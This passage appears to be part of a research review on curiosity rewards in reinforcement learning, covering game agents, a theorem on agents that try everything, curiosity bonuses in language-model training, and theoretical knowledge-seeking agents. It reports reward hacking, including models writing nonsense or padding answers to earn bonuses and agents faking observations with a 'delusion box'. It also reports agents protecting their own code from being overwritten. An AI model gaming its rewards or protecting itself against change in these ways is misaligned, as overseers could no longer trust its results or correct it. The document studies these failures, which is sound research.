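Counting rewards beyond death can also make an agent bolder. Suppose future curiosity rewards are worth 15 to an agent in its current room, 50 in an unexplored room across a gap, and 10 at the start of the game. A jump across the gap succeeds one time in five, and a failed jump is fatal. If nothing counts after death, the jump is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is less than 15, so the agent stays. If the next game counts too, the jump is worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, so the agent jumps. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained only on the random network distillation bonus found more rooms when their returns included bonuses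 from later games.

The same calculation shows that the agents' caution is fragile. If a game built a new level after every death, the start might also be worth 50, and dying on purpose would then be worth more than staying in the room. Neither study tested a game like that.

In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues report that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behavior in Pitfall! and suggest that the bonus stays high in dangerous situations because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen few of them. Death may help keep these situations rare by cutting each visit short.

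The paper also plots the bonus over one game, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms. Eight of the labelled spikes came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four came when it lost a life, so losing a life could itself earn a bonus. This is only one game, and the paper doesn't report how often agents played with danger or whether they died more often as a result.

Whether a curious agent avoids danger therefore depends on what is already familiar to it. The agents avoided death where it led back to something familiar, and they stayed near the skull when safer places had little new left to find. Neither curiosity reward included a term for survival.

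### Curiosity as a way to find bugs

Game studios have a use for agents that go where no designer expects. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the idea at the game company Electronic Arts. They built a map 500 metres on each side, with climbable walls, elevators and long sequences of jumps, and trained 320 agents in it at once. The agents received a novelty bonus and nothing else:

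$$R = 0.5\left(1-\frac{N}{500}\right)$$

Here N is the number of visits to the agent's current location, and a location counts as new if it is more than 5 metres from every earlier one. The bonus starts just below 0.5 and reaches zero at the 500th visit. Each agent restarted after a minute of play, usually from a location with few visits.

The agents covered about 90% of the map in around 24 hours. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas, even though they restarted the same way.

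The researchers had planted bugs in the map, such as a wall segment that a player could walk through and surfaces that froze anyone who touched them. To find such faults, the system recorded the routes agents took out of the playing area and where they were standing when time ran out. The agents found all the planted places where a player could get stuck, along with faults that nobody had planted. Some agents got caught between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and out of the map. Others climbed a badly sloped corner to a platform that should have been reachable only by elevator, or fell into a gap between two platforms and could not get out.

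As in Pong, the reward contained nothing about faults. The agent earned reward for reaching new places, and some of the routes there involved faults. Here, however, the testers wanted to know about the faults and could restart the game afterwards.

Exploring agents have also found bugs in real products. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a 2019 system that combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search and balances exploration against progress in the game. Its tests included two commercial combat games, and it found three new bugs that the developers confirmed.

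Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, object that pure exploration leaves designers to search through the data for the bugs, and that it is slow when they care about only one part of a map. Their agents receive a mixture of rewards:

$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{curiosity}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{imitation}} + r_{\text{goal}}$$

The curiosity part is random network distillation, and the imitation part rewards the agent for moving like a human expert. The algorithm draws α at random between 0 and 1 for each episode and gives the agent its value, so a single agent learns a range of behavior from imitation to exploration. The system then selects routes that reached the goal with α at 0.5 or more and had a high average curiosity reward. These routes are unusual, so they are likely to involve a bug or a shortcut. Sestini and colleagues report that this method had better coverage and found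 more bugs than the methods they compared it with.

In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game in less time than a single one, by three measures of coverage.

A curiosity reward isn't always the best way to explore a game map. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) uses a method that saves checkpoints across the map and restarts from the promising ones. This method covered far more of the map than reinforcement learning with a curiosity reward, and explored a 1.5 km by 1.5 km world within 10 hours on one machine.

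Coverage also misses some kinds of bug. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) looks for exploits in the hockey game NHL26 that let a player score on a high percentage of shots. An agent could visit the whole rink without finding one, so the method looks for varied ways of playing that score well. *CA2* (2026) notes that earlier work on game testing mostly maximized the number of states visited, and gives its agent information about which functions in the game's code are running.

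Researchers have also used curiosity to search for situations in which another AI system fails. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested systems for driving, aircraft collision avoidance and video games. The testing program keeps a collection of starting situations, runs the system from each, and uses random network distillation to score how unfamiliar the resulting events are. It then makes small changes to the situations that look most novel or most likely to cause a crash, and repeats the process. The program found more failures, of more distinct types, than the best earlier method. After the researchers used them to repair the systems, a second search found 73% fewer failures.

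### A theorem about trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies worlds in which an agent can make mistakes it can never undo. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such worlds by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. A video game that restarts after every death nearly meets this assumption.

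Their theorem concerns agents that maximize an ordinary task reward between 0 and 1. Let V^π be the discounted future reward that policy π can expect from the agent's current position, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the same quantity for the best possible policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

$$V^{*}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1$$

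in every computable environment, where h is everything that has happened to the agent before time t. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over time go to zero.

Both conditions compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. If the agent has fallen into a pit that no policy can escape, the best policy does just as badly, so the gap between them is zero.

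The theorem matters for curiosity because an agent has to explore a great deal to satisfy either condition. Cohen and colleagues describe three agents that do. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain, which is zero for a familiar source of noise. An agent can therefore ignore every noisy TV and still face the problem the theorem describes.

The theorem also needs an assumption that the paper calls "No Heaven", which means that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Given this, any event that stays within a strongly optimal agent's reach will happen with probability 1. "Within reach" means that a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan, carried out for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. The argument runs as follows:

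1. Suppose that the agent carries out some plan only n times, although the situation in which it could do so keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan's next trial, and then gives maximal reward forever.
3. This second world is computable, so the agent must also approach the best possible performance there.
4. The agent never makes the extra trial, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
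5. In the second world, the best policy would complete the trial and be worth 1. The agent's own value stays below 1, because there is no heaven in the true world. The gap never closes, which contradicts the agent's optimality.
6. The agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often.
7. If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε per trial, the chance of surviving n separate trials is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

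The agent can escape destruction only if its opportunities to destroy itself stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it permanently loses every means of destroying itself. They argue that this would be a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen can be dangerous. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, but it requires the opportunities to keep recurring at a steady rate.

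Suppose a machine has two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives nothing, and each pull has a 1% chance of breaking the machine, after which neither lever ever gives a reward again. Someone who knew this would never pull the right lever, but the agent can't rule out a world in which the next pull of that lever brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the guarantee covers that world too. So the agent can't stop pulling the right lever, though the pulls can become so rare that they reduce its reward very little on average. The machine survives 100 pulls with a probability of 37% and 500 pulls with a probability of 0.7%. Once it breaks, the agent is optimal because every policy earns zero.

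One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't believe it and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### Exploring under a mentor

The paper's alternative is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step it estimates how much it would learn about the world and its mentor's habits by letting the mentor choose the next few actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs.

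Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to its mentor goes to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn. If it kept deferring often, it would eventually gain more information than there is to gain. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible, and that rewards in the distant future count for little. The mentor needn't be an expert, but must be someone who won't cause the disaster.

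Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a one in five chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever once an agent entered it. Some cells further from the start gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of the steps.

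The comparison favours Mentee, since its mentor had been told where the traps were and the other agents had no such help. The guarantee also covers only exploration, so Mentee can still walk into a trap if it wrongly believes that a cell holds a reward. Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to parents, who let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck until the child can judge which unknown dangers to leave alone.

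### Agents that stop exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that explores less than asymptotic optimality requires, and it doesn't establish when the disaster would happen. The neural-network agents in mazes and Atari games aren't guaranteed to be optimal in every computable world. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and maximizes its expected reward, isn't asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

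They give a simplified example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to its never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent instead tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore stops trying, so it would never discover rewards that began at step 101.

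A curiosity bonus of more than 0.5 per try would change this decision, because the agent gives up only the 0.5 it could have had from the first action each time it tries the second and fails. It would keep trying for as long as the bonus stayed that high. It would do the same if the second action sometimes broke the machine, as long as the bonus outweighed the expected loss.

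## Curiosity bonuses in the training of language models

An agent that maximizes expected reward may stop trying alternatives too early, and language models have a similar problem in training. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. On mathematics problems, a program usually checks only the final answer, so the reasoning before it receives no separate reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that exploration in this training comes mainly from randomness in the choice of tokens. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups added curiosity bonuses to keep models trying different answers.

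### Better answers, but fewer kinds

Many of these groups use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker gives each answer a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage A more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose one of five answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Two correct answers always get the same advantage, even if their reasoning differs, so the formula does not prevent the rarer method from disappearing.

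Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, measured the narrowing in the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they extended GRPO training from 120 to 260 steps, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in many attempts fell from 65.8% to 61.6%. The effect was larger when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On a test set from outside the training data, training raised the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer from 69.0% to 74.7%. But the share of problems it solved with 16 attempts fell from 94.6% to 82.9%, because it no longer found some solutions that it could find before.

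The environment in these tasks contains no noisy television. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the next state is never random. Any noise has to come from the model, which can always write something improbable, long or incoherent, much as the agent in DeepMind Lab could always fire its gun.

### A bonus for improbable answers

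Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), reward the model for answers that it considers improbable:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

Here q is the question, oₜ is the answer's t-th token, and T is the answer's length. This is the surprisal from the first section, averaged over the answer, but it measures how surprising the model's own words are instead of an observation. Dai and colleagues call it a perplexity bonus.

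Without limits, this bonus would turn the model into its own television. For answers of a fixed length, the average bonus is highest when the model picks every token uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that earns ln(100,000), or about 11.5, and further training doesn't reduce it, because the model never comes to expect one token more than another. Dai and colleagues recognize the danger. They warn that the model might produce improbable answers of low quality, or never settle on a good way of answering. They therefore limit the bonus:

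$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big)$$

κ sets the limit, α scales the bonus, and the weight ω falls during training. Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with κ at 4 and ω at 1. The bonus can't exceed 0.25, so nonsense earns at most −0.75, while even the most predictable correct answer earns 1.

Dai and colleagues intend the bonus to penalize a wrong answer in surprising words less than a confident mistake. They prove that it raises the probability of correct answers most when they are improbable, and lowers the probability of wrong answers most when the model is confident in them. They also found that under plain GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. With the bonus, it stayed more confident in the correct ones.

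The limit may offer less protection than it seems, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation afterwards. If three answers are all correct and earn 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15 with their bonuses, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would give the same advantages. On questions that the model always answers correctly, the formulas therefore reward only improbable wording, unless every answer reaches the limit. Dai and colleagues don't report that this caused problems.

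Qwen3-4B-Base, a small general-purpose model, averaged 48.2% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks after training with GRPO and 50.6% after training with the perplexity bonus. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of about two of the exam's 30 problems.

The gain depended on reducing the bonus during training. The best schedule kept it strong at first and then removed it abruptly. When the bonus kept a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, and the share of AIME problems solved within 16 attempts fell below GRPO's on both the 2024 and 2025 exams. The model's choices stayed more random, but it found fewer solutions. The paper's main text describes no case of a model writing nonsense to earn the bonus, so this result is its closest parallel to a noisy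 TV.

Dai and colleagues' second bonus works with PPO, which trains an extra network to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will earn. They gave this network up to 16 output heads, trained each on a different random part of the data, and used the standard deviation of the heads' estimates as the bonus. With 16 heads, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

This bonus should better resist noise that the model generates itself. The heads may disagree about new nonsense at first, but nonsense almost always leads to a wrong answer. Once every head has learned this, their predictions agree and the bonus disappears, even if the nonsense is different each time. The average disagreement did fall steadily during training, though the main experiments didn't test nonsense.

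### Counting answers and filtering out noise

Dai and colleagues first tried a novelty bonus. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells, and counted how many fell in each cell. Most answers landed in the same few cells or next to them, so nearly every answer counted as familiar.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate counts with coin flips. Each time the model reaches some state, their algorithm flips 20 coins, records each as 1 or −1, and trains a network f to predict the results. The flips are random, so the best the network can do is output the average of all the flips it has seen for that state. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After N visits, the squares average about 1/N:

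$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|f(s)\|^2 \approx \frac{1}{N(s)}$$

where d is the number of coins. The network also gives similar outputs for similar texts, so it can estimate a count for a text that has never come up before. The bonus for an answer is

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{1}{N(s_i)}}$$

where l is the answer's length and I is the set of tokens that count towards the bonus. Dividing by l removes most of the incentive to pad an answer. If the algorithm simply added up a bonus for each token, an answer twice as long would earn about twice as much.

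Three filters decide which tokens belong to I:

1. The first keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest bonuses in each answer.
2. The second keeps only groups of adjacent tokens, and drops isolated ones.
3. The third removes text that has nothing to do with the problem. Zhang and colleagues list meaningless repetition, needless blocks of code, and rare characters "generated solely to chase the bonus".

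A language model can earn a novelty bonus by repeating itself, because the state is the whole text so far. The hundredth copy of a sentence therefore appears in a context that the model may never have produced before.

Even before reinforcement learning began, the highest bonuses went to new lines of reasoning and technical terms, but also to noise in the form of Python code and its output. The model had no tools for running code in this task, so it had made up the output.

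Zhang and colleagues then trained the mathematics model with and without the filters.

| Training | At least one correct answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| GRPO with the bonus and all filters | 67.4% | 42.2% |
| Without the first two filters | 65.6% | 41.2% |
| Without the third filter | 63.8% | 38.9% |

Without the third filter, training with the bonus gave worse results than plain GRPO on both measures. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a language model's own output can act as a noisy television. The evidence is indirect, because the paper doesn't report how often the model wrote such text or show that it did so more often during training.

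The third filter also depends on people knowing in advance what noise looks like, and a model could find kinds of noise that nobody has listed. Zhang and colleagues note that the filter can vary from task to task. Code, for example, is useless in a mathematics task where the model has no tools, but essential in a programming task.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also limit the bonus itself. They add it after computing the advantages, so that GRPO's division can't enlarge it. The bonus can increase a correct answer's advantage or reduce a wrong answer's penalty by at most half. But if every answer to a question is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the limit is zero too. The model then gets no bonus on the questions it can't yet solve, where exploration would be most useful.

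The bonus also restored only part of the lost variety. On the database queries from outside the training data, it raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 82.9% to 85.6%, but the model had solved 94.6% before training.

### Rewarding unusual mistakes

In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed a bonus for these unsolved questions. Their method applies random network distillation to whole answers, using two very small networks. In earlier tests, they computed the bonus after every token, and the model's performance fell severely. Every answer supplies short partial texts, but only long answers reach a 700th token, so the predictor trained mostly on short texts. Long texts stayed unfamiliar to it, so the bonus could reward the model for length alone.

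In the final version, only wrong answers earn the bonus:

$$R = \frac{c}{c+n}\;\alpha\;\frac{e - e_{\min}}{e_{\max} - e_{\min}}$$

Here e is the predictor's error on the answer, and the minimum and maximum are taken over all answers in the current batch. The researchers set α to 0.5 and c to 40, and n presumably counts training steps. They add R after computing the advantages, as Zhang and colleagues do. In the example with one correct answer out of five, the correct answer keeps its advantage of 2. At the start of training, the most unfamiliar wrong answer can rise from −0.5 to 0, so the model stops learning to avoid it. If all five are wrong, the most unfamiliar one can rise from 0 to 0.5, and training then makes it more likely.

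That could lead to a new idea, but also to nonsense. The rescaling also stops the bonus from fading as the predictor learns, as an ordinary novelty bonus would. Even when the predictor has become familiar with every kind of answer, the least familiar wrong answer in the batch still earns the full α. Only the factor c/(c+n) reduces the bonus over time. It falls to one half at step 40 and about 14% at step 250, when training on the number puzzles described below ends.

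The method's largest gain in the main comparison was on the hardest puzzles, in which the model has to combine four numbers into an equation with a given result. Accuracy rose from 38.7% with GRPO to 47.4%, averaged over five runs that varied by about 5 points. On easier school mathematics problems, it rose from 80.8% to 82.5%. The 22% improvement on the 2024 AIME reported in the abstract is a relative gain, from 9 of the 30 problems solved to 11.

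Gao and colleagues report no case of a model writing nonsense to earn the bonus. The answers were longer than with GRPO, which they attribute to more complex reasoning, and the higher accuracy supports this explanation. But they also observe that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. Since only wrong answers earn the bonus, some of the extra length could be padding.

### Variety in summaries and conversation

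Many tasks have no single correct answer for a program to check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. RLHF also reduces the variety of a model's responses. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, write ten summaries of each text before and after RLHF. The share of short word sequences in the summaries that were distinct fell from 40% to 21%.

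Their bonus is the prediction error of a forward model, like the one Pathak and colleagues used in Doom. The model receives a representation of the text so far and the next token, and predicts the representation of the longer text. The text so far and the token fully determine the longer text, so a good enough forward model would make no errors. The equivalent of a noisy television would have to be text whose representation the forward model can't learn to predict.

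The bonus is zero whenever the model picks its most probable token, so it rewards only less likely choices, which make up about 20% of all tokens. The bonus raised the share of distinct word sequences from 21% to 28%. The reward model's score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95, but the language model had been trained on that same reward model. In another test, GPT-4 rated the responses of models trained on general instructions, and the model with the bonus scored 5.68 out of 10, compared with 5.35 without it.

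When Sun and colleagues extended the bonus from 20% of tokens to all of them, variety in the summaries stayed about the same, but the reward model's score fell to 0.88. Quality on general instructions also fell significantly. The paper's main text doesn't describe any other gaming of the bonus.

RLHF already includes a penalty that could help. It grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model, so it is large for nonsense that the original model would almost never write. Gao and colleagues left this penalty out of their training because it lowered accuracy, so their method relies more on the limits they placed on the bonus.

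*ExTra* (2026) instead measures novelty by the distance between numerical representations of whole answers. This requires no extra training, but the measure also has to distinguish a new idea from unusual wording.

### Whether these models are curious

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers shouldn't use the word curiosity for methods like the perplexity bonus. The researchers, who include Schmidhuber, find four ingredients in the earlier work on curiosity:

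1. The agent has a component that predicts its environment and can learn.
2. This component improves from what the agent is currently observing.
3. The agent earns an intrinsic reward for the improvement.
4. The agent chooses its actions with this reward in mind.

A fifth ingredient applies when the agent has to choose for itself what to investigate. For language-model agents, Amayuelas and colleagues add that the improvement must last after the text that produced it has left the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account.

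They claim that current agents "explore stochastically" instead. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so a higher temperature, more attempts or a search through different lines of reasoning all draw different samples from the same fixed function. In their example of an agent studying a new material, an agent that explores stochastically generates various hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the experiment that would best distinguish the hypotheses, and use the result to choose the next one.

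They criticize *CDE* by name because its perplexity bonus measures the model's own output rather than how an environment responds. This also makes the bonus vulnerable to self-made noise, since an agent can change its own output at will but can't choose the result of an experiment. The criticism fits the disagreement bonus less well, because that bonus depends on predictions of what a checker outside the model will accept.

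The strongest reply, which Amayuelas and colleagues discuss, is that a model can learn without changing its weights. As an agent reads the results of its actions, its predictions improve, and some researchers describe this as an approximate form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could provide the first two ingredients. They answer that the agent still doesn't choose actions for what it expects to learn from them, and that what it has learned is lost when the context ends. They cite a 2026 experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues, who trained a policy to maximize the learning progress of a model with fixed weights. The method worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment.

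Amayuelas and colleagues claim that current agents "do not explore curiously" when choosing actions, which is more than their paper can show. They write that when a system's predictions happen inside a neural network, researchers should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. Many language-model agents work this way. An agent that designs a good experiment may be comparing what it would learn from each option, even though no separate part of the program computes a reward for learning. By their own standard, they should claim only that nobody has yet shown that current agents explore curiously.

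The requirement that learning must last is also questionable. A person who will forget an experiment tomorrow can still be curious about its result today, so lasting memory seems to affect how useful curiosity is more than whether it is present. An agent could also save its findings in a file and read them later, which the paper's definition allows. The definition's first ingredient would exclude simple novelty bonuses, which reinforcement learning researchers have long treated as a form of curiosity even though they are based on counts rather than predictions.

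Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Amayuelas and colleagues propose giving an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and checking whether it prefers the most informative one. If the agent has a separate curiosity signal, removing that signal should make the preference disappear. To test memory, they would clear the agent's context but keep its stored notes, and measure whether its predictions are still better than before it explored.

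## What a perfect maximizer of each curiosity reward would do

In the experiments so far, a failure could come from the learner or from the reward. The agent that kept firing its gun in DeepMind Lab might have stopped if its model had been good enough to learn what a shot does to a wall. To separate the two causes, theorists assume a perfect agent, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, considers every plan and follows the one with the highest expected reward. If this agent still watches the television, the reward is at fault. Nobody could run such an agent on a real computer, and Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) stress in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that these agents are models of rational behavior, not practical algorithms.

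### Surprise in a world without chance

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Like AIXI, it considers every world that a computer program could generate. A common choice of starting beliefs gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simple worlds count for more. After each observation, the agent discards the programs that would have produced a different one. Its utility for a history h is

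$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs still consistent with h. The agent does best when it reaches a history that very few programs could have produced, because it has then ruled out nearly all the others. A close relative uses −log ρ(h), the surprisal of the whole history.

Both formulas reward improbable observations, as prediction error did in the maze with the television. They work here because nothing in these worlds is random, so the agent learns something from every surprise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that surprisal-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal when every possible world is deterministic and computable.

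Aslanides and colleagues explain what changes when chance enters. The probability that the agent gives to its next observation e is

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

where w is the agent's degree of belief in world ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e in that world. An observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, or because the world itself is random, and a reward for improbability doesn't separate the two. This is why the agent in the first section's example preferred the random screen to the switch.

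An agent that considers only deterministic worlds can't recognize that the screen is random. Any program that matches the images so far must generate that exact sequence, so each new image rules out more programs and the agent treats it as a discovery. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau conceded that his 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

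Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore replaced improbability with information gain. Their agent also considers worlds with chance in them, and its reward is the drop in the entropy H of its beliefs:

$$r = H(w_{\text{before}}) - H(w_{\text{after}})$$

On average, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section. A random screen gives the agent no reward once all the remaining possible worlds assign the same probabilities to its images. Orseau and his colleagues prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

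They also prove that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps. An agent at the bottom of a pit can learn nothing more, so by falling in it loses everything it could have learned elsewhere. The asymptotically optimal agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem don't have this reason to avoid traps, because their standard of success ignores opportunities they have already lost to one. But the information-seeking agent stays out of the pit only because it can learn more outside. If the last unknown fact were at the bottom, the same reward would give it a reason to jump in.

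### A box that fakes observations

A perfect agent might also game its reward by tampering with its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box", which stands for any device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent chooses both a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world.

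An agent with a task reward programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds for an r̄ of 0.5. An agent with a goal uses the box to fake the observations that count as reaching the goal, if that is quicker than reaching it. An agent rewarded for correct predictions uses the box to show itself something easy to predict, and so stops observing the real world.

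The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. The agent's utility formula gives the same result. Faked observations come from a program the agent wrote, so they are equally consistent with every possible world that has a delusion box. Faking can therefore never lower ρ(h) below the combined weight of all those worlds. The true world makes up only part of that weight, so the agent can lower ρ(h) further by looking at real observations. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use" the box.

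They call their reasoning an argument, not a proof, and they assume a deterministic world. In a world with static, the same agent could collect improbable observations forever without faking any. Orseau said one could well consider this self-delusion. A reward for information gain also removes this problem, since neither static nor a faked picture changes what a perfect agent believes about the world.

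In the second half of the paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. The agent with a task reward then behaves like one whose only task is to survive, because losing its code is the only threat to its endless supply of fake reward. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it can't learn without it, but survival alone earns it no reward. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports only the claim that the agent would keep observing the real world, and doesn't cover what it would do there.

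### An alarm that may never ring

Ignoring static is only part of exploring well. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, an October 2026 preprint by Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, examines whether an agent that perfectly maximizes a curiosity reward also collects the best evidence available. AI assistants contributed to every stage of the work, including the proofs, but the main examples are simple enough to check by hand.

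One example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses one of two permanent modes:

- **Inspection.** The first observation reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- **Play.** The first observation is random. The display then stays on and shows a coloured digit. The agent's button sets the digit, and a fair coin sets the colour.

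After startup, the agent's observations alternate between the display and the alarm, which it can hear in both modes. The agent knows the rule for the colours from the beginning, so it can learn nothing from the display.

To compare the two modes, Viteri and his co-workers ask whether someone with one agent's records could convincingly forge the other's. This is easy with the inspecting agent's records. The forger copies the alarm observations, follows the other agent's rule for pressing buttons and tosses a coin for each colour. The forged records have exactly the same probabilities as the other agent's real ones, whether or not the alarm ever rings.

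The reverse is impossible. Suppose the playing agent has checked the alarm 1,000 times and it has been silent each time. The agent's records are the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, so any method of guessing the missing startup answer from them must guess "it will ring" with the same probability p in both cases. The guess is wrong with probability p if the alarm never rings and 1 − p if it rings later, so the chance of error is at least one half in one of the two cases. A coin flip makes it exactly one half in both. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could still ring after that.

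The general measure of this error, which statisticians call the deficiency, is

$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_{G}\,\sup_{Q}\; d\big(G E(Q),\, T(Q)\big)$$

E is the evidence the agent has, T is the evidence someone wants to reproduce, G is a method for turning E into T, and Q is a possible world. The distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The deficiency is the smallest worst-case distance, across possible worlds, that any method can achieve. An agent that inspects with probability s has a deficiency of (1 − s)/2, which is zero if it always inspects and one half if it never does.

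### Why counts and surprise skip the inspection

The machine has four possible observations, and a count bonus gives a reward of 1/√N for the Nth appearance of each. In inspection mode, the dark display and the silent alarm both produce a zero, and at most two observations in the whole history differ from it, so the agent can earn at most about 16.4 over 64 steps. If it chooses play mode and always presses the button for the digit 1, it sees each colour about 16 times and the silent alarm about 31 times, which earns it roughly 23. The bonuses shrink in both modes, but more slowly when the observations are more varied.

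Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this bonus skips the inspection when the scoring horizon is 64 steps or more. They chose 64 only because it is convenient for the proof. If the agent adds up its bonuses forever, every policy's total is infinite, so the totals can't be used to rank policies.

In the room with the screen and the switch, a count bonus eventually drew the agent away from the screen. Here the first choice is final, so the agent can't wait for the display to become familiar.

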